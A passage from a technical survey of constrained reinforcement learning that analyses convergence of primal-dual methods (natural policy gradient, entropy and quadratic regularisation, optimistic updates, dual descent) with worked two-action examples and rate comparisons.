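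A multiplier that changes too slowly may not reach λ* before training ends. If the revised study kept the first version's 20,000 steps per update, each run had 1,750 updates. On Button1 at a limit of 10, λ had to rise from 1 to about 8. Adam with a step size of 0.035 can do this in 200 updates. For the running total in the PI rule to produce the same rise with K_I = 10⁻⁴, the violations must add up to about 70,000, an average of 40 per update over the whole run.

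## Convergence of the average policy: natural policy gradient primal-dual

Updating the multiplier slowly prolongs the overshoot, and λ may not reach λ* before the run ends. The earliest convergence proofs for primal-dual reinforcement learning still assume slow updates, because the policy can then be treated as fully trained each time λ changes.

### Proofs with separate timescales

According to *Finite-Time Analysis of Three-Timescale Constrained Actor-Critic and Constrained Natural Actor-Critic Algorithms* (Panda and Bhatnagar, 2023), Borkar published the first actor-critic algorithm for CMDPs in 2005 and proved that it converges with a tabular policy and critic. Bhatnagar and Lakshmanan extended the proof to function approximation in 2012. Both results concern the long-run average reward and cost per step instead of discounted sums.

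These algorithms update the critic, the policy and the multiplier λ at every time step n, with step sizes that shrink at different speeds, such as n^−0.6, n^−0.8 and n^−1 respectively. With these sizes, after a million steps the critic's step size is about 16 times the policy's, which is about 16 times the multiplier's, and both ratios keep growing. Late in training, the critic nearly catches up before the policy changes much, and the policy nearly settles before λ changes much. The proof can therefore analyze each update as if the slower quantities were fixed and the faster ones had already converged.

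In these theorems, "converges" means the policy and the multiplier approach a limit as the number of steps goes to infinity. A run that oscillates for a billion steps before settling still meets this definition. In *Last-Iterate Convergent Policy Gradient Primal-Dual Methods for Constrained MDPs*, Ding, Zhang and colleagues (2023) object that convergence can be arbitrarily slow and that oscillation and overshoot remain possible over any finite time. They add that algorithms with two timescales are hard to tune.

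With function approximation, the limit may also be only a stationary point, where the gradient is zero. This condition is weak in the two-action problem, because the policy gradient of the Lagrangian is zero at every p when λ = 1. If η_λ/η_p falls slowly during training, then near the solution each sixteenfold reduction in this ratio halves the swing of λ around 1 but doubles the swing of θ. The multiplier therefore converges to λ* while the policy oscillates more and more widely.

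Panda and Bhatnagar proved the first finite-time rate for a three-timescale algorithm of this kind with function approximation. Their critic is linear in the state's features and learns from one continuous stream of experience. The algorithm keeps λ between 0 and a large constant. It needs on the order of ε^−2.5 samples, ignoring logarithmic factors, to bring the squared gradient of the Lagrangian below ε, so halving the gradient takes about 32 times as many samples.

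An earlier analysis of unconstrained actor-critic training found the same rate, and Panda and Bhatnagar consider it significant that constraints do not worsen it. But the rate is for reaching a stationary point, which leaves out much of the added difficulty of the constrained problem. For a global optimum, they cite a 2022 result by Zeng and colleagues that requires on the order of ε^−6 samples in the tabular setting.

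### The natural gradient

Ding, Zhang and colleagues, in *Natural Policy Gradient Primal-Dual Method for Constrained Markov Decision Processes*, proved in 2020 that a primal-dual method with constant step sizes reaches the global optimum on average, and they gave a rate. They changed the policy update to

θ ← θ + η_p F(θ)† ∇(J_R − λJ_C), with F(θ) = E[∇log π_θ(a | s) ∇log π_θ(a | s)ᵀ]

The Fisher matrix F measures how sharply the action probabilities respond to each parameter, and † marks a pseudo-inverse, which ignores directions that leave the policy unchanged. A plain gradient step is tiny in states that the policy rarely visits or where it is nearly deterministic, and multiplying the gradient by the pseudo-inverse of F removes this effect. TRPO moves in the same direction, since F is the curvature of the KL divergence, but it fixes the size of the policy change instead of the step size.

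Suppose that the policy is a table with one parameter θ(s, a) for each state and action, and that it chooses actions with probabilities proportional to exp θ(s, a). The natural gradient step then adds η_p A_L(s, a)/(1 − γ) to each parameter, where A_L = A_R − λA_C. For the probabilities, this means

π_{t+1}(a | s) = π_t(a | s) · exp(η_p A_L(s, a)/(1 − γ)) / Z_t(s)

where Z_t(s) makes them add up to one. Online learning theory calls this rule multiplicative weights. The size of the step does not depend on how often the policy visits the state. In the two-action problem with η_p = 2 ln 2 and λ = 0, each update multiplies the odds of action A by 4, so p goes from 0.5 to 0.8 to 0.94.

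The multiplier update is the usual one, except that λ also has a cap:

λ ← min(λ_max, max(0, λ + η_λ(J_C − d))), with λ_max = 2/((1 − γ)ξ)

Rewards lie between 0 and 1, so no return exceeds 1/(1 − γ), and the Slater bound gives λ* ≤ 1/((1 − γ)ξ). The cap is twice this bound, and the proof below uses the factor of two.

### The theorem

The theorem for tables makes five assumptions:

- Rewards and costs per step lie between 0 and 1.
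- Some policy stays below the limit by a margin ξ > 0.
- The algorithm knows J_C and every advantage exactly.
- Training starts from λ = 0 and equal action probabilities, though the proof also works from other starting points.
- The number of updates T is known in advance, and the step sizes are η_p = 2 log|A| and η_λ = 2(1 − γ)/√T, where |A| is the number of actions.

Let G_t = J_R(π*) − J_R(π_t) be the reward gap at update t and v_t = J_C(π_t) − d the violation. Then

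average of G_t ≤ 7 / ((1 − γ)²√T)

max(0, average of v_t) ≤ (2/ξ + 4ξ) / ((1 − γ)²√T)

These constants come from the longer journal version that Ding and colleagues published in 2025. The 2020 paper gives 4 and 1/ξ + 4ξ, with a multiplier step size half as large.

Reaching an error of ε takes on the order of 1/ε² updates. The theorem's main attraction is that this count does not depend on the number of states or actions. In the longer version, Ding and colleagues also analyse the plain policy gradient with projection. Its error shrinks only as 1/T^(1/4), the bound grows with the number of states times the number of actions, and the starting policy must earn at least as much reward as π*.

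The dependence on γ is less favourable. At γ = 0.99, the largest possible return is 100, and the bound on the reward gap drops below 100 only after 490,000 updates. It takes 4.9 billion updates to reach 1. The theorem gives the scaling of the error but can't be used to choose a training length.

### How the proof works

Neither reward nor cost improves steadily, because each policy step raises J_R − λ_t J_C for the current λ_t, which can happen while the reward falls or the cost rises. The proof therefore uses sums over all updates, as in the online learning analysis of regret, the amount by which a sequence of choices does worse than the best fixed choice.

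1. **Bound the policy's regret.** The policy faces a reward r − λ_t c that changes at every update. A standard identity writes the advantage of π* over π_t as an average of A_L over the states and actions that π* visits. The multiplicative rule turns this average into the KL divergence from π* to π_t, minus the divergence from π* to π_{t+1}, plus a term in log Z_t. Summing over updates cancels all the divergences except the first and last, which leaves at most log|A|. The improvement in the weighted objective bounds log Z_t, and these improvements also cancel apart from the small changes in λ. The result is

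 average of (G_t + λ_t v_t) ≤ log|A|/(η_p T) + 1/((1 − γ)²T) + 2η_λ/(1 − γ)³

2. **Bound the multiplier's regret.** Expanding the square of λ_{t+1} − λ for any fixed λ between 0 and λ_max, and summing, gives

 average of (λ − λ_t)v_t ≤ (λ − λ_0)²/(2η_λ T) + η_λ/(2(1 − γ)²)

3. **Add the two bounds.** The terms λ_t v_t cancel, so (average of G_t) + λ · (average of v_t) is at most the sum of the two right-hand sides. A large η_λ raises some of the terms and a small one raises another, which is why η_λ shrinks as 1/√T.

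4. **Set λ = 0 for the reward gap.** With the theorem's step sizes, the right-hand sides add up to at most 6.5/((1 − γ)²√T), slightly below the stated bound.

5. **Set λ = λ_max for the violation.** If the average violation V is positive, step 3 gives (average of G_t) + λ_max V ≤ δ, where δ is again of order 1/√T. This does not yet bound V, because policies that break the limit can earn more than π* and make the reward gap negative. Slater's condition limits that gain. It makes λ* finite, and exceeding the limit by V on average earns at most λ*V of extra reward. So (λ_max − λ*)V ≤ δ, and since λ_max is at least 2λ*, V is at most 2δ/λ_max.

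In the two-action problem, ξ = 0.5 and λ_max = 4. If the average cost is 0.6, the average reward is 0.1 higher than under π*, so the left side in step 5 is −0.1 + 4 × 0.1 = 0.3. The multiplier must be larger than λ* = 1 because at 1 the extra reward would cancel the penalty.

Step 5 also needs a single policy whose reward and cost equal their averages over the run. Such a policy exists because visit tables can be averaged, as in the argument for the zero duality gap, so the proof does not need concavity in the policy's parameters.

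### Function approximation and sampled gradients

With a neural network policy, the natural gradient is the vector w that minimises the average of (A_L(s, a) − w · ∇log π_θ(a | s))². This regression fits exactly for a tabular policy, but a network with fewer parameters than the table leaves an error, which enters the bounds.

The 2020 paper covers smooth policies of any form, but the violation shrinks only as 1/T^(1/4), because the duality gap may no longer be zero. The reward gap still shrinks as 1/√T, up to a constant error that depends on how well the regression fits and how well the starting states and actions cover those that π* visits. The longer version proves a 1/√T rate for both the reward gap and the violation. It splits the regression error into an estimation error, from limited samples, and a transfer error, which measures how badly even the best fit predicts values in the states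 that π* visits.

The new bound is not better in every respect. In the 2020 bound, the effect of the regression error on the violation vanishes as T grows, whereas in the new one it stays. The errors that remain also have large multipliers. For policies that are log-linear in fixed features, the transfer error ε_bias adds

(2 + 4/ξ)/(1 − γ)² · √(|A| ε_bias)

to the reward gap. With γ = 0.99, ξ = 10 and four actions, keeping this term below 1 requires a mean squared error of about 4 × 10⁻¹⁰ in action values that can be as large as 100. No trained critic comes close.

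Sampling replaces the exact values with estimates from K simulated episodes per update. Each episode stops with probability 1 − γ after every step, so its undiscounted total is an unbiased estimate of the discounted return. For tabular policies, sampling raises the 2020 paper's bound on the expected reward gap from 4/((1 − γ)²√T) to 5/((1 − γ)²√T) + 1/((1 − γ)K√T), so the rate is still 1/√T with K = 1. For general policies, the regression needs enough samples at every update, and the sampling error falls only as K grows. The longer version reduces the total number of episodes needed for an error of ε from order 1/ε⁶ to order 1/ε⁴, so halving the error takes 16 times as many episodes instead of 64. These bounds hold in expectation over the sampling, so a single run can do worse.

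Ding and colleagues tested the 2020 method on a random problem with 20 states, 10 actions and γ = 0.8, setting both step sizes to 1. The reward gap and constraint violation fell quickly to zero. With many samples, the method did about as well as the dual descent algorithm of Paternain and colleagues, which needed roughly ten times the computation because it took ten policy steps for each multiplier step.

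### Cancellation between updates

The theorem bounds the positive part of the average violation, max(0, average of v_t), so a very safe policy at one update can offset an unsafe one at another. It does not bound the average of max(0, v_t), where safe policies cannot offset unsafe ones.

The two measures can be far apart in the two-action problem. With the theorem's step sizes, η_p = 2 ln 2 and η_λ = 2/√T, the policy still cycles. Without the factor p(1 − p), it swings almost all the way to both ends, so p is close to 1 for most of the time that the policy violates the constraint. The values in the table come from the continuous-time equations.

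| Updates T | η_λ | Theorem's bound on average violation | Actual average violation, at most | Consecutive updates over the limit | Average of max(0, v_t) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.063 | 0.19 | 0.03 | 65 | 0.25 |
| 10,000 | 0.020 | 0.06 | 0.01 | 200 | 0.25 |
| 100,000 | 0.0063 | 0.019 | 0.003 | 630 | 0.25 |

The results are well within the theorem's bounds, and the average violation shrinks as 1/√T. But longer training uses a smaller η_λ, so each period over the limit lasts longer, roughly 2√T updates. The average of max(0, v_t) does not improve with longer training.

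Ding and colleagues show that tightening the limit by an amount of order ε during training can eliminate the average violation. This takes on the order of 1/ε² updates and reduces the reward by an amount also of order ε. In the two-action problem with T = 10,000, training with a limit of 0.49 would be enough to keep the average cost at or below 0.5, although the cost would still stay near 1 for about 200 updates at a time.

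### Deploying the average policy

To use the theorem's guarantee, a designer has to deploy the average policy. Lu and colleagues object that this requires storing every policy from training and that the limit holds only in expectation over the random draw.

A network with a million parameters takes about 4 MB, so storing 500 policies from a typical PPO run takes 2 GB, but storing one for each of the 490,000 updates in the earlier calculation would take about 2 TB. A designer who needs only one draw can pick the update number at random before training and save only that policy.

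The random draw is the more serious problem. In the two-action run with T = 1,000, p is above 0.95 in about 47% of the policies and below 0.05 in another 47%. The average policy has a cost close to 0.5, but almost none of the individual policies do. If the designer draws a new policy for every episode, the average cost over many episodes approaches the limit. If the designer draws one policy and installs it on a robot, the robot has an almost even chance of taking the costly action nearly every time.

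The single policy in step 5 of the proof has the same average reward and cost without the draw, but computing it requires the visit frequencies of every policy in the run. This is feasible for small tabular problems but impractical for neural networks, where designers usually deploy the final policy instead. The theorem does not cover that policy.

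## Convergence of the final policy

Designers who deploy the final policy need a guarantee for that policy, which theorems about averages do not provide. Adding two terms to the Lagrangian can provide one. An entropy bonus gives each multiplier a unique optimal policy, and a quadratic term on λ pulls the multiplier towards zero and reduces the effect of past errors over time. Optimistic updates achieve the same goal by changing the gradient steps instead of the Lagrangian.

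### An entropy bonus

In the two-action problem, the entropy of the policy is H(p) = −p log p − (1 − p) log(1 − p). It is zero for a deterministic policy and largest at p = 0.5. With a weight τ on entropy, the Lagrangian becomes

L_τ = p − λ(p − 0.5) + τH(p)

For a fixed λ, its only maximum is at

p = 1/(1 + e^(−(1 − λ)/τ))

At λ = 1, where every policy used to tie, the best policy is now p = 0.5. The dual function loses its corner and becomes

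D_τ(λ) = 0.5λ + τ log(1 + e^((1 − λ)/τ))

The slope of the dual function at λ is 0.5 − p, where 0.5 is the cost limit and p is the cost of the best policy for that λ. Lu and colleagues use the same property in general CMDPs, where the entropy bonus makes the dual function differentiable.

The bonus also allows training against a fixed multiplier, because the best policy for λ* is now unique and stochastic. But λ has to be very accurate. With τ = 0.01, λ = 0.99 gives p = 0.73 and λ = 1.01 gives p = 0.27.

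When policy and multiplier move together, the bonus acts as friction. The policy's equation becomes

dθ/dt = η_p (1 − λ − τθ) p(1 − p)

Without the bonus, the quantity (λ − 1)²/2 + (η_λ/η_p) cosh θ stayed constant, so training followed a closed loop. The bonus makes this quantity change at the rate −η_λ τ θ(p − 0.5). Since θ and p − 0.5 always have the same sign, the quantity falls whenever p differs from 0.5, and training converges to the solution.

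Near the solution, an entropy weight τ has the same effect as a proportional gain of 4τ in the PID rule. With η_p = 1 and η_λ = 0.04, the amplitude of each oscillation cycle is 45% of the previous one at τ = 0.05, and the oscillation disappears at τ = 0.4.

Entropy regularisation makes the final policy more random than the best one. This does not show in the two-action problem because the best policy there already has the highest possible entropy. In other problems, the best regularised policy can lose up to τ log|A|/(1 − γ) of reward, where |A| is the number of actions. With ten actions, γ = 0.99 and τ = 0.01, this bound is 2.3, while returns can be as large as 100.

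### A quadratic term on the multiplier

Adding (μ/2)λ² to the Lagrangian, which λ minimises, changes the multiplier update to

λ ← max(0, (1 − η_λ μ)λ + η_λ(J_C − d))

λ now loses a small fraction of its value at every update, and only a violation can replace the loss. At rest, therefore,

J_C − d = μλ

With μ = 0.05, the two-action problem settles at λ = 1 and p = 0.55, which exceeds the limit of 0.5. The weighted-average integral term in the section on PID control has the same defect.

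Montenegro, Papini and colleagues (2024), in *Last-Iterate Global Convergence of Policy Gradients for Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, derive a formula that explains this violation. For a fixed policy with violation g, the best multiplier is max(0, g)/μ. Substituting it into the Lagrangian leaves

J_R − max(0, g)²/(2μ)

This is a quadratic penalty with weight c = 1/μ and no multiplier. With μ = 0.05, c is 20, and the earlier formula p = 0.5 + 1/c also gives 0.55.

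Tightening the training limit by μλ* removes the violation. In the two-action problem, a training limit of 0.45 brings the cost to 0.5. λ* is unknown before training, but the Slater bound is at least λ*, so tightening by μ times that bound is enough. If the bound is loose, the limit is tighter than necessary and the policy earns less reward.

The quadratic term still gives the dual function a curvature of at least μ everywhere, so λ has a single best value and the effect of an early error shrinks at every update. The term also damps the oscillation directly, but only weakly at these settings. With μ = 0.05, η_λ = 0.04 and no entropy bonus, each cycle has 88% of the previous cycle's amplitude.

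### Regularising both variables

Ding and colleagues put the same weight τ on both terms in 2023. Their regularised method updates policy and multiplier simultaneously with a single step size η:

π_{t+1}(a | s) ∝ π_t(a | s) · exp(η Q_t(s, a))

λ_{t+1} = (1 − ητ)λ_t + η(J_C(π_t) − d), kept between 0 and a cap

Q_t is the action value for the reward r − λ_t c − τ log π_t. The last term is large for unlikely actions, so the method also keeps every action's probability above a small minimum.

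The proof bounds a single distance, the KL divergence from the regularised solution to the current policy plus half the squared error in λ. After t updates, this distance is at most e^(−ητt) times its starting value, plus a constant term of order η/τ. A small τ reduces the bias from regularisation but slows the decay and increases the constant term. To bring the reward gap and the violation below ε, Ding and colleagues set τ to order ε² and η to order ε⁴. The constant term is then of order ε², which is small enough because a KL divergence of ε² changes returns by order ε. The decay rate ητ is of order ε⁶, so the method needs about 1/ε⁶ updates, up to a logarithmic factor.

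This bound does not depend on the number of states and depends only logarithmically on the number of actions. The theorem's only stated assumption is Slater's condition. The rate is the same for log-linear policies if the features predict action values with a mean squared error of order ε⁸.

The two-action problem shows how τ and η must relate. Near the solution, each update multiplies the size of the oscillation by about

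√((1 − ητ)² + η²/4)

which is below 1 only if τ exceeds roughly η/8. At η = 0.1, that threshold is 0.0125.

A sensitivity test on a random tabular problem with γ = 0.9 gave the same pattern. At η = 0.1, the oscillation died out for τ = 0.1 and τ = 0.05 but persisted for τ = 0.01. The larger weights also reduced the reward more. Reducing η to 0.01 made the oscillation at τ = 0.01 less frequent and gave the best reward, but slowed convergence. The exact threshold depends on the problem, so the numerical agreement is partly luck.

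Ding and colleagues also prove that tightening the limit by a suitable amount makes the final policy satisfy the original limit. In their experiment with the limit tightened by 0.1, the final policy ended strictly inside the original limit.

### Optimistic updates

An optimistic step corrects the outward drift of simultaneous gradient steps by replacing the current gradient g_t with

2g_t − g_{t−1}

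which adds the latest change in the gradient as a forecast of the next one. The step then bends inwards. In the two-action problem with η_p = 1, optimistic steps shrink a small oscillation by about 15% per turn at η_λ = 0.04 and by more than half at η_λ = 1, whereas plain simultaneous steps enlarge it at both settings. The resting point does not move, because the forecast is zero once the gradients stop changing.

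Moskovitz and colleagues built their method, ReLOAD, on this idea. They prove that making only the multiplier optimistic does not guarantee convergence in general, although it would let the policy use any standard reinforcement learning algorithm. For example, in the game with payoff xy, one optimistic player and one ordinary player circle the solution without reaching it.

The lemma does not rule out damping through the multiplier alone. An optimistic multiplier step is a proportional gain with K_P fixed at η_λ. In the two-action problem, this gain almost exactly cancels the growth that simultaneous steps cause, leaving nothing to damp the cycle. A PI controller can use a much larger gain. The critical value in the earlier example, K_P = 1.6, is 40 times η_λ.

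Moskovitz and colleagues prove that the final values converge when both players are optimistic, even if the policy uses multiplicative updates and the multiplier uses plain gradient steps. Their theorem gives a rate only when the problem has curvature, which the Lagrangian of a CMDP lacks because it is linear in both the visit frequencies and λ. The theorem covers updates of visit frequencies, but a deep reinforcement learning agent updates its policy. Ding and colleagues list no rate for the version of ReLOAD that updates the policy.

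Ding and colleagues do prove a rate for an optimistic method of their own that updates the policy directly. In each round it does the following for both policy and multiplier:

1. Take a trial step from the current point with the gradient from the previous round.
2. Measure the gradient at the trial point.
3. Go back to the current point and take the real step with the new gradient.

The distance to the set of solutions shrinks by a constant factor per round, so reaching an error of ε takes on the order of log²(1/ε) rounds. Besides Slater's condition, the theorem assumes that every state has a positive starting probability and that all optimal policies have the same state visitation frequencies.

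The constant factor can be extremely close to 1. One example has 20 states, 10 actions, γ = 0.9, a uniform start and a Slater margin of 1, with the theorem's unspecified problem constant set to 1. Under the worst-case mismatch between visited and starting states, the bound on the squared distance takes more than 10²⁵ rounds to halve.

The method does far better than its bound guarantees. In the random tabular problem with γ = 0.9, Ding and colleagues used step sizes of 0.05, 0.1 and 0.2, all at least 400 times larger than the theorem allows. The distance to the optimal policy fell in a straight line on a logarithmic scale with all three, and fell fastest with 0.2.

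They also compared four methods on this problem, all with a step size of 0.1. The unregularised natural policy gradient method oscillated, and its final policy violated the constraint. The regularised method damped its early oscillation and ended slightly below the best reward. The optimistic method hardly oscillated and earned the highest reward. The PID method did not oscillate but ended far from the optimum, probably because it used the shared step size rather than tuned gains. In a separate run, ReLOAD's policy version also converged, but more slowly than the optimistic method at the same step sizes.

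### General policies, several constraints and finite horizons

The proofs by Ding and colleagues assume a tabular setting or log-linear policies, and a single constraint, though they describe the extension to several constraints as straightforward. Montenegro and colleagues explicitly cover several constraints, as well as continuous states and actions. They regularise only the multiplier λ and update it after the policy.

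The method can also learn a distribution over policy parameters. It draws one set of parameters at the start of each episode and follows that policy, which can be deterministic, throughout. The randomness that a constrained optimum may need then comes from this draw instead of from each action. The same framework can limit risk measures, such as the average cost of the worst episodes, instead of the expected cost.

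Instead of a particular kind of policy, the theorem assumes gradient domination. For every λ, the gradient of the Lagrangian must satisfy

‖∇L‖^ψ ≥ α · (distance of L from its best value) − β, with ψ between 1 and 2

so the gradient can be small only when the policy is nearly the best one for that λ. The constant β allows some slack.

The two-action problem shows how demanding this condition is. When λ is slightly above 1 and ψ = 1, the gradient is (λ − 1)p(1 − p) and the distance from the best value is (λ − 1)p. Without slack, the condition reduces to 1 − p ≥ α, which fails for any fixed α as p approaches 1. Lu and colleagues make the same objection in general terms, noting that the rate depends on constants that may be unbounded.

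Lu and colleagues also describe the method in *Truly No-Regret Learning in Constrained MDPs* (Müller and colleagues, 2024). It regularises both the primal and dual variables, allows several constraints and does not need a start distribution that covers every state. However, it applies only to tasks with a fixed number of steps, and its bound is of order 1/ε¹⁰.

### Dual descent without a covering start distribution

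Dual descent minimises the smooth function D_τ(λ). For each λ, an inner loop trains the policy almost to completion, and the outer loop updates λ once. Ying and colleagues showed in 2022 that an entropy bonus lets this approach end with a single usable policy. Their method reaches an error of ε in about 1/ε² policy updates but needs a start distribution that covers every state.

The October 2026 paper by Lu and colleagues removes that assumption and then the inner loop. Each round of their algorithm has three steps:

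1. Starting from the previous policy, take K natural gradient steps on the reward r − λ_t c with an entropy bonus τ.
2. Measure the violation J_C − d of the new policy.
3. Update λ with step size β and quadratic weight μ, keeping it below a cap from Slater's condition.

After the last round, the algorithm fixes λ and trains a new policy against it for J more steps, where J is of order log(1/ε). This new policy is the one deployed.

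Coverage is a strong requirement in practice. A robot that always starts from its charging station has zero probability of starting in any other state, so bounds that contain 1/ρ_min, such as the one for the May 2026 augmented Lagrangian method, are infinite.

Lu and colleagues avoid it by working with the largest error over all states, however rarely the policy visits them. If λ changes by Δ, the best action values change by at most Δ/(1 − γ) in any state. Because the best regularised policy is proportional to exp(Q/τ), its log-probabilities then change by at most 2Δ/(τ(1 − γ)). With one constraint, the slope of D_τ therefore changes by at most 1/(τ(1 − γ)³) per unit of λ for any start distribution, so ordinary gradient descent on λ converges.

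With an inner loop of order log(1/ε) steps, the method needs about 1/ε⁴ policy updates without the quadratic term and 1/ε² with it. At ε = 0.1, the quadratic term reduces the number of updates by a factor of 100, ignoring constants, because it makes errors from early rounds fade instead of adding up.

### Why one policy step per round is enough

With K = 1, the algorithm becomes an ordinary primal-dual loop. The policy never reaches the best response to the current λ, but the proof shows that it stays close enough for convergence.

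Let L_t be the largest difference in log-probability between the current policy and the best policy for λ_t. One natural gradient step with step size (1 − γ)/τ sets the new policy proportional to exp(Q/τ), where Q comes from the old policy. Three facts bound the new error:

- The value lost by the old policy equals τ/(1 − γ) times its average KL divergence from the best one.
- That divergence is at most L²/2 if the log-probabilities differ by at most L.
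- An error of e in the action values shifts the new log-probabilities by at most 2e/τ.

Together they give

L_new ≤ γ/(1 − γ) · L_old²

Each step squares the error, so K steps square it K times. The two-action problem has no future rewards, so γ is 0 and a single step reaches the best policy exactly.

The exponent in the theorem follows from balancing this against the movement of λ. Set τ and μ to order ε:

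1. λ moves by order β per round, so the best policy's log-probabilities move by order β/ε. (The paper prints the movement of λ as order βμ, but its step sizes follow from order β.)
2. After K steps, the policy lags behind by order (β/ε)^(2^K). The measured violation is wrong by the same order.
3. Because λ forgets a fraction βμ of its past in each round, these errors add up to a total error in λ of order (β/ε)^(2^K)/ε.
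4. A small τ makes the policy sensitive to λ, which multiplies the error by another 1/ε.
5. The final error is at most ε if β is of order ε^(1 + 3/2^K). λ then needs on the order of 1/(βμ) = 1/ε^(2 + 3/2^K) rounds to settle.

The table evaluates this formula at ε = 0.1 with all constants set to 1.

| Policy steps per round, K | Exponent | Rounds | Total policy steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.5 | 3,162 | 3,162 |
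| 2 | 2.75 | 562 | 1,125 |
| 3 | 2.375 | 237 | 711 |
| 4 | 2.19 | 154 | 616 |
| 5 | 2.09 | 124 | 620 |

Most of the gain comes from the second and third steps. As K grows, the exponent approaches 2, the same as for the method with a full inner loop.

Squaring the error L and multiplying it by γ/(1 − γ) shrinks it only when L is below (1 − γ)/γ, which is 1/9 at γ = 0.9. The algorithm therefore begins with order log(1/ε) steps with λ fixed at its initial value. Without this warm start, Lu and colleagues can prove only a bound of order 1/ε⁵ for K = 1.

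The same condition restricts β. With γ = 0.9, τ = μ = 0.1, one constraint and violations of up to 10, the proof requires β below about 1.4 × 10⁻⁵. The theorem's bound on the initial error in λ then takes about 1.6 million rounds to fall to a third of its starting value. The table's figure of 3,162 is useful for comparing rates but not for estimating training time.

### Rates and assumptions

The table compares the guarantees for policies stored as tables, ignoring logarithmic factors except in the second row. Most entries follow the comparison by Lu and colleagues.

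| Method | Policy updates for an error of ε | Start must cover every state | Other conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ding and colleagues, regularised | 1/ε⁶ | Sources disagree | Minimum probability for every action |
| Ding and colleagues, optimistic | log²(1/ε) | Yes | Unique optimal visit frequencies, possibly tiny constant |
| Moskovitz and colleagues | No rate | No | Updates visit frequencies |
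| Montenegro and colleagues | 1/ε² | Yes | Gradient domination, possibly unbounded constants |
| Müller and colleagues | 1/ε¹⁰ | No | Fixed number of steps per episode |
| Augmented Lagrangian, May 2026 | 1/ε⁶ | Yes | Inner loop |
| Lu and colleagues, dual descent | 1/ε² | No | Inner loop |
| Lu and colleagues, single policy step | 1/ε^3.5 | No | Warm start |

In the first row, Lu and colleagues mark the regularised method as needing coverage, but Ding and colleagues state that it does not and assume only Slater's condition in the theorem.

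At ε = 0.1, 1/ε⁶ is a million updates and 1/ε^3.5 is about 3,200, roughly 300 times fewer. Halving ε multiplies the first count by 64 and the second by about 11. These counts leave out the constants, which differ between the proofs.

### How far the theorems are from deep reinforcement learning

Most of these results do not cover neural networks. Lu and colleagues come closest with an extension to log-linear policies. It fits action values by regression on a small, fixed set of state-action pairs. With n features, at most n(n + 1)/2 pairs are enough, and the algorithm can choose them once before training. The rate stays at 1/ε^3.5 if the features can represent every action value to within order ε⁴.

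They describe this as a weaker requirement than the ε⁸ of Ding and colleagues, but the ε⁸ is a mean squared error, so its square root is also of order ε⁴. The newer condition is therefore no weaker in order, and its measure of error is stricter because it limits the error at every state and action.

The main theorems also assume exact gradients. Lu and colleagues analyze the case where the critic's error is at most e. At their step size, the policy's log-probabilities can then be off by as much as 4e/(τ(1 − γ)²), which is 40,000e when γ = 0.9 and τ = 0.01. Keeping this bound below 0.1 requires critic errors under 0.0000025, for values that can reach 10. Trained critics may affect the policy less than this worst case, but the theorem doesn't guarantee it.

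The experiments behind the October 2026 results are small. Lu and colleagues used the two-armed bandit, a cliff-walking task with 21 states and a treasure-hunting task with 25. They set K = 1 and ran 50 warm-up steps, 950 rounds and 50 final steps. They compared the new method with ReLOAD, the regularised method of Ding and colleagues, the augmented Lagrangian, the method of Müller and colleagues, and the accelerated dual descent of Ying and colleagues. The new method converged fastest and did not oscillate.

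The tuning does not seem to have favoured it. Lu and colleagues searched four settings for their own method and 75 each for two of its rivals. Two features of the tasks make the result less informative, however:

- Every run started from a uniformly random state, so the coverage assumption held and the experiments did not test the benefit of removing it.
- The treasure task allows an expected discounted cost of only 0.01, where hitting a landmine costs 1 before discounting. As Moskovitz and colleagues found, limits this close to an extreme tend to cause little oscillation.

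The step sizes were also outside the range the theorem covers. In the treasure task, where τ = μ = 0.0001 and γ = 0.9, the theorem covers β up to about 2 × 10⁻⁷, but the smallest value in the search was 10⁻⁴.

The bandit experiment used τ = μ = 0.01, and the reported reward gap and violation both converged to zero. The resting-point formula instead predicts a violation of about 0.01, with a cost of 0.31 against a limit of 0.3. The difference is small, but a designer who cannot exceed the limit would have to use a tighter one.

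The methods with weaker guarantees have been tested in larger experiments. Moskovitz and colleagues tested ReLOAD on simulated robots with neural-network policies and report that it improved strong baseline algorithms on difficult constraints. Montenegro and colleagues compared their algorithms with existing methods on constrained control problems. Lu and colleagues leave large control tasks and general function approximation to future work.

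Entropy bonuses are common in deep reinforcement learning, and SAC-Lagrangian has one by design. The bonus is meant to encourage exploration, but the two-action problem suggests that it also damps the multiplier, by an amount that depends on the step sizes. With η_p = 1 and simultaneous plain gradient steps, a small oscillation dies out only if τ exceeds η_λ/4. Many implementations allow the bonus to shrink during training, which could let the oscillation return near the end of a run, just before the final policy is saved.

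## Giving the multiplier to the policy as an input

The methods in the previous section change the Lagrangian or the gradient steps so that training ends with one policy close to the limit. Calvo-Fullana and colleagues instead train a policy that takes the multiplier as an input. The agent keeps updating the multiplier after training, so it switches between behaviours and meets its limits over time.

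### A task that no fixed weights can solve

Their example is a monitoring task with three states, R0, R1 and R2. From R0 the agent must move to R1 or R2, and from either of those it can stay or return to R0. It earns a reward of 1 for each step in R0 and must spend at least a third of its time in each of R1 and R2. Written as a cost constraint, the R1 requirement gives each step outside R1 a cost of 1 and limits the average cost to 2/3. The R2 requirement has the same form, so there are two multipliers, λ1 and λ2.

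The solution is to choose between the two allowed actions with equal probability in every state. The agent then spends a third of its time in each state, and no policy can do better because the agent must spend two thirds of its time in R1 and R2 together. A deterministic policy fails because it always leaves R0 for the same region and neglects the other.

With fixed multipliers, the agent earns 1 per step in R0, λ1 in R1 and λ2 in R2, up to a constant. The table lists the best behaviour for each combination. Swapping R1 and R2 gives the remaining cases.

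| Multipliers | Best behaviour | Long-run share of time |
|---|---|---|
| λ2 < λ1 < 1 | Alternate between R0 and R1 | R0 1/2, R1 1/2, R2 none |
| λ1 = λ2 < 1 | Return to R0 after every visit | R0 1/2, R1 and R2 share 1/2 |
| λ1 = 1, λ2 < 1 | Any mix of R0 and R1 | R2 none |
| λ1 > 1, λ1 > λ2 | Stay in R1 | R1 all |
| λ1 = λ2 > 1 | Stay in the first region reached | One region all |
| λ1 = λ2 = 1 | Anything | Anything |

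In any single run, every row except the last violates a requirement. In the last row, the agent earns 1 per step wherever it is, so the right policy earns the same return as one that stays in R1 forever.

The duality gap is still zero. When both multipliers equal λ, the dual function is 1/2 − λ/6 up to λ = 1 and λ/3 beyond it. Its minimum is 1/3, which equals the best achievable share of time in R0. Solving the dual problem therefore gives the optimal value and multipliers, but, as in the bridge task, it doesn't identify a policy, because all policies tie at λ*. Choosing the right one among them means solving the original problem.

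### Training over many multipliers, then updating them in use

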